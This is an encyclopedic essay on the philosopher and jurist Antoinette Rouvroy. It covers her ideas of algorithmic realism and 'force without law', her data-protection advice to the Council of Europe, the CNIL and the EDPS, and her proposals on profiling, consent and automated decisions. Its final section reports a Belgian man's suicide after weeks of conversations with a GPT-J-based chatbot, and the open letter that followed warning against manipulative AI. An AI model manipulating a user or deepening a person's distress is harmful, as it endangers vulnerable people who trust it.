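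Another reason for her caution about self-improvement was that customers of an insurer that rewards exercise might pay someone else to run with their fitness bracelet, which would improve their score but not their health. Focusing on personal scores also draws attention away from pollution and poverty, as she had already argued about genetic tests.

The session's chairs, the jurist Sonia Desmoulin-Canselier and the psychiatrist Bernard Granger, objected most directly to the concept. They asked Rouvroy to distinguish between imagined and real artificial intelligence, and told her that some of what she said was far from how it actually performs. They noted that a program that tells dogs from cats goes wrong after two or three small manipulations. An audience member thought she made the technology sound almost omnipotent.

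Rouvroy replied that she had never claimed machines were superior to people, and that the danger lies in acting on their results without interpreting them. She quoted Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA: "We kill people based on metadata." This is a strong answer, because an unreliable correlation can do more harm than a reliable one when somebody acts on it, and she had already explained that larger datasets contain more correlations due to chance. Her reply about Amazon's patent on shipping parcels before customers order them is weaker. She said that whether the method works was not the issue, because the ambition reveals an ideology. That is fair as criticism of an ideology, but a patent does not show that anyone's behaviour has changed. When Ehrenberg asked for empirical studies of use, she referred him to the work of several sociologists and to a project with the University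 of Montreal on AI in the courts.

She also conceded that the effect of a computed recommendation depends on how people respond to it, which limits the whole theory. Some judges will always follow a recommendation, others never will, and many will sometimes. Employees whose superiors punish mistakes harshly will tend to follow the machine so that the responsibility falls on it.

AI has become far more capable since 2021, so the remark about dogs and cats is dated, although skill at many tasks does not by itself give a system power over a particular person's conduct. This progress also creates a difficulty for Rouvroy's account, which describes systems that avoid language and never ask people to explain themselves, whereas a chatbot converses with its users and may ask for their reasons. In April 2023 Rouvroy joined Yves Poullet and others in a public warning entitled "We are not ready for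 manipulative AI". Manipulation through conversation fits her concern with people's reasons, but it needs a different explanation from the reflex that leads someone to buy a ticket to Pisa.

### Algorithmic realism and "force without law"

From 2023 Rouvroy gave several talks on "algorithmic realism", her term for treating computed output as if it were reality. The idea builds on her argument at Stiegler's seminar in 2014 that a digital reality presented as unconstructed was replacing truth. In 2021 she described algorithmic models as neither true nor false, only reliable enough to justify a course of action. Algorithmic realism begins when people forget this. For example, a parole board might use a risk score to decide whom to interview first, but once its members take the score as a fact about the prisoner, they see no reason to hold the interview. One of the talks, in December 2023, focused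 on the danger to justice.

The chapter "Le réalisme algorithmique" appeared in August 2025 in *Vocabulaire critique de l'intelligence artificielle*, a critical vocabulary of AI edited by the philosopher Thierry Ménissier. Ménissier and Berns were among the coordinators of *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle à travers les dispositifs et les pouvoirs* (2023), a journal issue on the ethics of AI. The chapter gives algorithmic realism its own entry in a reference work. The term is newer than the vocabulary of governmentality for which Rouvroy became known.

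"Force sans loi" ("Force without law"), published in the journal *Le Portique* in January 2025, turns to political power. Its subtitle links "algorithmic capitalism" to "democratic crises" and introduces the word "hyperagents". Rouvroy had already addressed economic power in *La gouvernementalité algorithmique* (2016), where she asked what was completely new about this form of government compared with capitalism and neoliberalism. The emphasis on agents is a bigger change, because the 2013 account has hardly any. In that account, automatic data collection obscures its purposes, and no one in particular seems to govern.

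A Spanish article of May 2025, "Fuerza sin ley", places the hyperagents in "the Trump-Musk era". Rouvroy had already discussed Elon Musk in an interview in April 2022, days after Twitter accepted his offer to buy the company, when she said that he was creating a space in which he would be "almost sovereign". The word recalls the oldest of Foucault's regimes, in which power belongs to a person, and it fits her view that the older regimes persist. Resistance to a person's power is also easier to picture, since voters and courts can confront an owner but not a correlation. But the concern of 2013 remains, as the University of Namur's research portal lists a further paper in preparation, titled "Algorithmic Realism: An Eclipse of the Common".

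## Data protection law and advice to public authorities

Rouvroy came to data protection law through Yves Poullet, who directed the Namur centre when she joined it. She published with him and contributed to his own work. Poullet (2009) thanked her in *La loi des données à caractère personnel* for her part in MIAUCE, a European project on surveillance technology. One application the project studied reads people's gaze and facial expressions to infer how they feel about a product or a television programme.

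Poullet's article rejects the comforting idea that the internet is a "global village", where everyone knows everyone's business and honest people have nothing to fear. Villagers could drop their public role behind the walls of their homes, he argues, and they could guess who knew what. A man who came home late, for example, knew which neighbour would notice and whom she would tell, and he could act accordingly. Internet users have much less idea of who is watching them or what the watchers conclude.

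### Privacy as a condition of democracy

*The Right to Informational Self-Determination and the Value of Self-Development* (Rouvroy and Poullet, 2009) starts from a December 1983 judgment of the German Constitutional Court. The court struck down some provisions of a new census law, which the federal parliament had passed unanimously and opponents had challenged. It held that individuals may in principle decide for themselves when others disclose and use their personal data, a right lawyers call "informational self-determination".

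Rouvroy and Poullet reject the idea, which the phrase can suggest, that people own their data and may keep or sell them. They rely on the court's reasoning, which derived the right from human dignity and the free development of the personality. The court also explained that, without this right, people who expect the authorities to record who attends a political meeting may stay at home. They then lose a chance to form their own views, and democracy suffers because it depends on citizens who speak and act.

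Rouvroy and Poullet value privacy because it protects people's capacity to develop, change their minds and take part in public life, not as an end in itself. Control over data and being left alone are two means to that end. Rouvroy and Poullet also worried that, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists data protection separately from privacy, lawyers might come to treat data protection as a technical matter and forget the dignity and autonomy it serves.

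This matters in practice for consent. Suppose a company offers everyone €10 a month for a record of the meetings they attend. Each sale is voluntary, but if most people accept, those who refuse become conspicuous and attendance falls. On the property view, nobody has grounds to complain, but if privacy is a condition of democracy, a legislature has a reason to forbid the deal even when both sides want it. Such a ban is somewhat paternalistic, and it is unclear from the theory which deals are harmful enough to forbid.

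### Profiling and the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is responsible for Convention 108, a 1981 treaty on the automatic processing of personal data. In January 2008, the consultative committee that advises on how to apply the treaty received a commissioned report on profiling from Namur. *Application of Convention 108 to the profiling mechanism* (Dinant, Lazaro and colleagues, 2008) set out ideas for the committee's future work. Rouvroy and Poullet were among its five authors, who signed it as their personal opinion.

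A treaty about personal data is hard to apply to profiling. If a shop finds that customers who order after midnight return more goods, the finding isn't about any particular person, but it begins to affect individuals when the shop refuses to let a night-time customer pay by invoice.

According to the University of Namur, its team then had two contracts to prepare a preliminary draft of a recommendation on profiling, one from May to September 2008 and the other from June to December 2009. Rouvroy worked on both with Poullet, Jean-Marc Dinant, Christophe Lazaro and Denis Darquennes.

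In November 2010, the Council's Committee of Ministers adopted Recommendation (2010)13, which does not bind states. It defines a profile as a set of data that characterises a category of people and that somebody intends to apply to an individual. It advises governments to let people find out whether an organisation has profiled them and what logic it used, and object to important decisions based on profiling alone.

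Of Rouvroy's advisory work, this project has the most direct connection to an official text, because the contracts were for a draft of that text. But the project records name a team, not the writer of each passage, and no source attributes a particular clause to her.

In the Council of Europe's *Profiling and Convention 108+* (2019), Poullet and a different co-author, Frénay, reviewed developments since the recommendation. The ministers adopted a successor, Recommendation (2021)8, on 3 November 2021. According to the law firm Allen & Overy's note *Council of Europe updates Recommendation on profiling to align with Convention 108+*, the update was made because profiling and its effects had changed radically in ten years and the old text no longer matched the modernised convention. No source shows that Rouvroy took part in the revision.

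### The CNIL's foresight committee

The CNIL created its foresight committee in May 2012 to bring in outside views on technology and privacy, and Rouvroy joined that year. Her best-documented contribution is a slightly earlier interview. Between September 2011 and April 2012, CNIL staff interviewed 42 experts, including Rouvroy, Poullet and Bernard Stiegler, about what privacy would look like in 2020. *Vie privée à l'horizon 2020* (Coutor, Delcroix and colleagues), the first of the CNIL's "Cahiers IP", summarised the answers. The booklet covers her interview, not her work on the committee, and notes that the opinions in it are not necessarily the CNIL's.

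She disagreed with several of the others. Daniel Kaplan, who ran a think tank on the internet, supported projects that give customers a copy of the data companies hold about them. For instance, a shopper could use her purchase history from a supermarket to work out her carbon footprint. Rouvroy considered such projects a little naive if they ignored profiling and companies' ambition to predict what people will do. The shopper would learn nothing from her own receipts about the model the supermarket has built from millions of other people's.

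On biometrics, she traced the appeal of using "the body as a password" to a presumption that the body doesn't lie. The lawyer Alain Bensoussan wanted to "liberate" biometrics, with safeguards, so that people could pay with a finger if they found it convenient. Another of the experts, the campaigner Jérémie Zimmermann, pointed out that nobody can revoke a fingerprint as they would a stolen password.

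Coutor and colleagues also attribute two proposals to Rouvroy. The first is to keep data mining and profiling out of sectors where a society's ideas of justice require democratic debate about the criteria of merit, need or dangerousness. The booklet doesn't list these sectors, but she would presumably include the courts. The second is to make the handling of digital traces part of companies' social responsibility, so that a firm would try to reduce its impact on the "informational environment" as it might reduce its pollution. The first proposal is much stronger because it would remove a practice instead of relying on firms to moderate it. No source shows that the CNIL acted on either proposal.

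The University of Namur lists her role on the CNIL committee as "since 2012" with no end date, on a page that also includes her teaching for 2026-2027. This suggests that she is still a member, but an old role can stay on a university page for years, and only the CNIL can confirm the committee's current membership.

### "Of Data and Men"

The committee for Convention 108 published *Of Data and Men*, a report Rouvroy wrote alone, on 11 January 2016, while states were still negotiating the modernised convention. Rouvroy (2016) first describes big data, then goes through the draft treaty and proposes specific changes. The report carries a disclaimer that the views are hers and not necessarily the Council of Europe's.

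She begins the legal part with anonymity, because data protection law generally stops applying once data are anonymous. She cites a study by MIT researchers of three months of credit card records, with no names or card numbers, from 1.1 million people. Four random pieces of information were enough to single out 90 per cent of them. Someone who knew when and where a colleague had bought a coffee, a pair of shoes, a lunch and a train ticket could probably find the rest of that colleague's purchases.

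Perfect anonymity would not solve the problem either. If a bank has learned from a hundred thousand anonymous customers which habits go with missed payments, it needs only a few facts about a new applicant to classify him. Rouvroy writes that for building a profile, "our neighbours' data are as good as our own". Giving people ownership of their data doesn't help, because the applicant would need rights over his neighbours' data too, and they would have the same claim on his. She concludes that what needs protecting is relational and therefore collective, and asks how a law on personal data could take account of that, though she doesn't have a full answer.

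Rouvroy proposes that anyone who wants to anonymise data should first assess the risk that somebody will re-identify the people the data describe, tell those people the result, and repeat the assessment as other datasets become available. She calls this "far from a perfect solution", partly because nobody can list all the data that might be combined with a given set.

Rouvroy is more critical of consent. Drawing on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, she explains that people rarely change a default setting that stores their data because changing it takes effort for an uncertain reward, they assume that whoever chose the default knew best, and companies remind them of the personalised services they would lose. She also cites American survey evidence that people give up their data mostly out of resignation, not because they think they are getting a good bargain.

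Rouvroy calls the requirement of free and informed consent "purely illusory", yet proposes to tighten it. Companies would have to guarantee that consent was the person's own choice, not obtained by offering benefits in exchange or by manipulating how the options appear on the screen. These positions are easier to reconcile if strict conditions serve mainly to restrict companies, few of which could meet them, than if consent is meant to let individuals protect themselves.

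Discrimination law has a similar weakness. It protects people by listing characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin and religion, whereas profiling produces groups that nobody has named. Rouvroy's example is recruitment software for call centres, which may favour candidates who belong to two social networks over those who belong to one or three. Rejected candidates who belong to three networks don't know that they form a group, so they can't complain together as people who share a religion usually can.

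Lists of sensitive data have the same problem, since software can infer illness from shopping. Rouvroy repeats a claim by the consultancy Deloitte that a supermarket database can reveal a person's state of health about as accurately as a medical examination. She took it second-hand from a report on civil rights, which is weak support for such a strong claim. Her argument requires only a much weaker one, since even a modest correlation between purchases and diabetes gives an insurer a reason to want shopping records.

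Rouvroy drafted treaty wording for several of her proposals, two of which concern automated decisions. The draft convention gave people a right to know "the reasoning underlying data processing" when somebody applies the results to them. Rouvroy thought this unrealistic for software that learns by itself, because a person may not be able to follow its steps. She wanted people to have a right to the reasons for the decision instead, with their specific circumstances taken into account. If a bank refuses a loan, an account of how the software weighed four hundred variables might satisfy the draft. Under her version, a bank employee would have to explain why this applicant should not have this loan, and could not simply cite a low score from the computer. The applicant could then dispute the answer, and somebody would have to take responsibility for it.

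The employee may follow the score and then invent a respectable reason. Rouvroy accepts that people's accounts of their motives may be partly fabricated, but she still values the capacity to give them. However, a fabricated reason protects the applicant only if someone can compare it with what the bank does in similar cases.

The other amendment on automated decisions, which deals with that comparison, would oblige organisations to show the supervisory authority that their automated decisions have no discriminatory effects incompatible with equal opportunities. Victims can seldom prove indirect discrimination because they cannot inspect the software and because its users usually do not intend to discriminate. She acknowledged a legal obstacle, since it was uncertain how far the European Convention on Human Rights' ban on discrimination applies between private parties.

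The report ends with two "meta-rights", an idea she had developed with Thomas Berns in 2010. One is the ability to disobey, which includes not doing everything a model predicts. The other is the ability to account for one's own actions, whatever the profile suggests. The amendment on reasons gives the second some practical form, but the first is harder to turn into law. It might stop an insurer from raising a driver's premium because an app predicts he will speed, but much ordinary insurance also charges people for things they haven't yet done.

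### What became of the proposals

In 2017 the committee issued its advice on big data, the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the protection of individuals with regard to the processing*. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, prepared the drafts. Germany and Ireland objected to the text, and three other countries abstained.

Several of the Council of Europe's recommendations resemble Rouvroy's. Organisations should assess the risk of re-identification and review the assessment regularly. If there are signs of discrimination, they should demonstrate that there is none. A human decision-maker should be free to depart from a computed recommendation, although this protects the decision-maker's freedom more than that of the person profiled. However, when it asked for explanations, the Council of Europe kept the wording that Rouvroy had criticised, "the reasoning underlying the processing".

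The guidelines do not name her, and no source shows that her report changed them. Mantelero knew the report, in which she thanks him for his comments on the legal part. She also cites his earlier work on consent. Either could have influenced the other, or both could have drawn on existing law, such as the EU discrimination rules that have shifted the burden of proof in this way since 2000.

The binding protocol that modernises Convention 108 follows neither of her amendments on automated decisions. It keeps the right to know the reasoning underlying the processing and does not include her sentence on discriminatory effects. The protocol opened for signature on 10 October 2018, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report.

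### The EDPS Ethics Advisory Group

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, announced an Ethics Advisory Group on 28 January 2016, less than three weeks after the date on Rouvroy's report. Rouvroy was one of its six members. The others were Jaron Lanier, Jeroen van den Hoven, Luciano Floridi, J. Peter Burgess and Aurélie Pols (Oxford Internet Institute, *Luciano Floridi appointed to EU's New Ethics Advisory Group*, 2016). In the decision that set up the group, the EDPS asked it to analyse the ethical dimensions of data protection and appointed the members for two years from 1 February (EDPS, 2016). They were unpaid, and the EDPS expected them to work independently.

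Rouvroy seems to have had a smaller part than most of the other members. The EDPS's *An ethical approach to fundamental rights* describes a workshop for the data protection community where four members led the discussion sessions, while she and Lanier were to join the debates. The same four signed the final report, in which Burgess, Floridi and colleagues (2018) thank Lanier and Rouvroy for their advice but do not list them as authors, so it would be wrong to cite the report as hers.

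The report, *Towards a Digital Ethics*, discusses how Europeans understand values such as dignity, autonomy, solidarity and justice. According to DataEthics' *New Report*, it argues that these values need rethinking because digital technology changes the conditions of being human. This argument is close to Rouvroy's concerns, but no source identifies any passage as hers. The report had no legal force. It was followed by a public consultation on digital ethics, with a questionnaire based on the group's work (EDPS, 2018).

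Rouvroy has also assessed research proposals as an independent expert, on ethical and legal panels for the European Commission's health biotechnology programmes and for the French national research agency.

### The letter on manipulative AI

In late March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man in his thirties who had spent six weeks in intensive conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. According to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, an American start-up had built it on GPT-J, an open-source language model. The Brussels Times' headline, *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT*, names a different product, but the article identifies the model as GPT-J. The man's widow was convinced he would still be alive without the chatbot. Her testimony is a serious warning, but it cannot establish how much the conversations contributed,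 because he had already been very anxious about the environment for some time.

Rouvroy, Poullet and the Namur law professor Élise Degrave were among the academics who responded with the open letter "We are not ready for manipulative AI – urgent need for action". The signatories argued that people can become attached to a program even when they know it is a program, so a notice saying "you are talking to a machine" does not protect them enough. They asked for public information campaigns, for developers to take responsibility for safeguards, and for stricter rules in the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation.

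Mathieu Michel, the Belgian state secretary for digitalisation, had spoken to the family and called the death "a grave precedent". The EU's 2024 AI Act bans some manipulative systems and requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines. The European Commission's 2021 proposal already contained versions of both rules, and no source shows that the letter affected the final wording.
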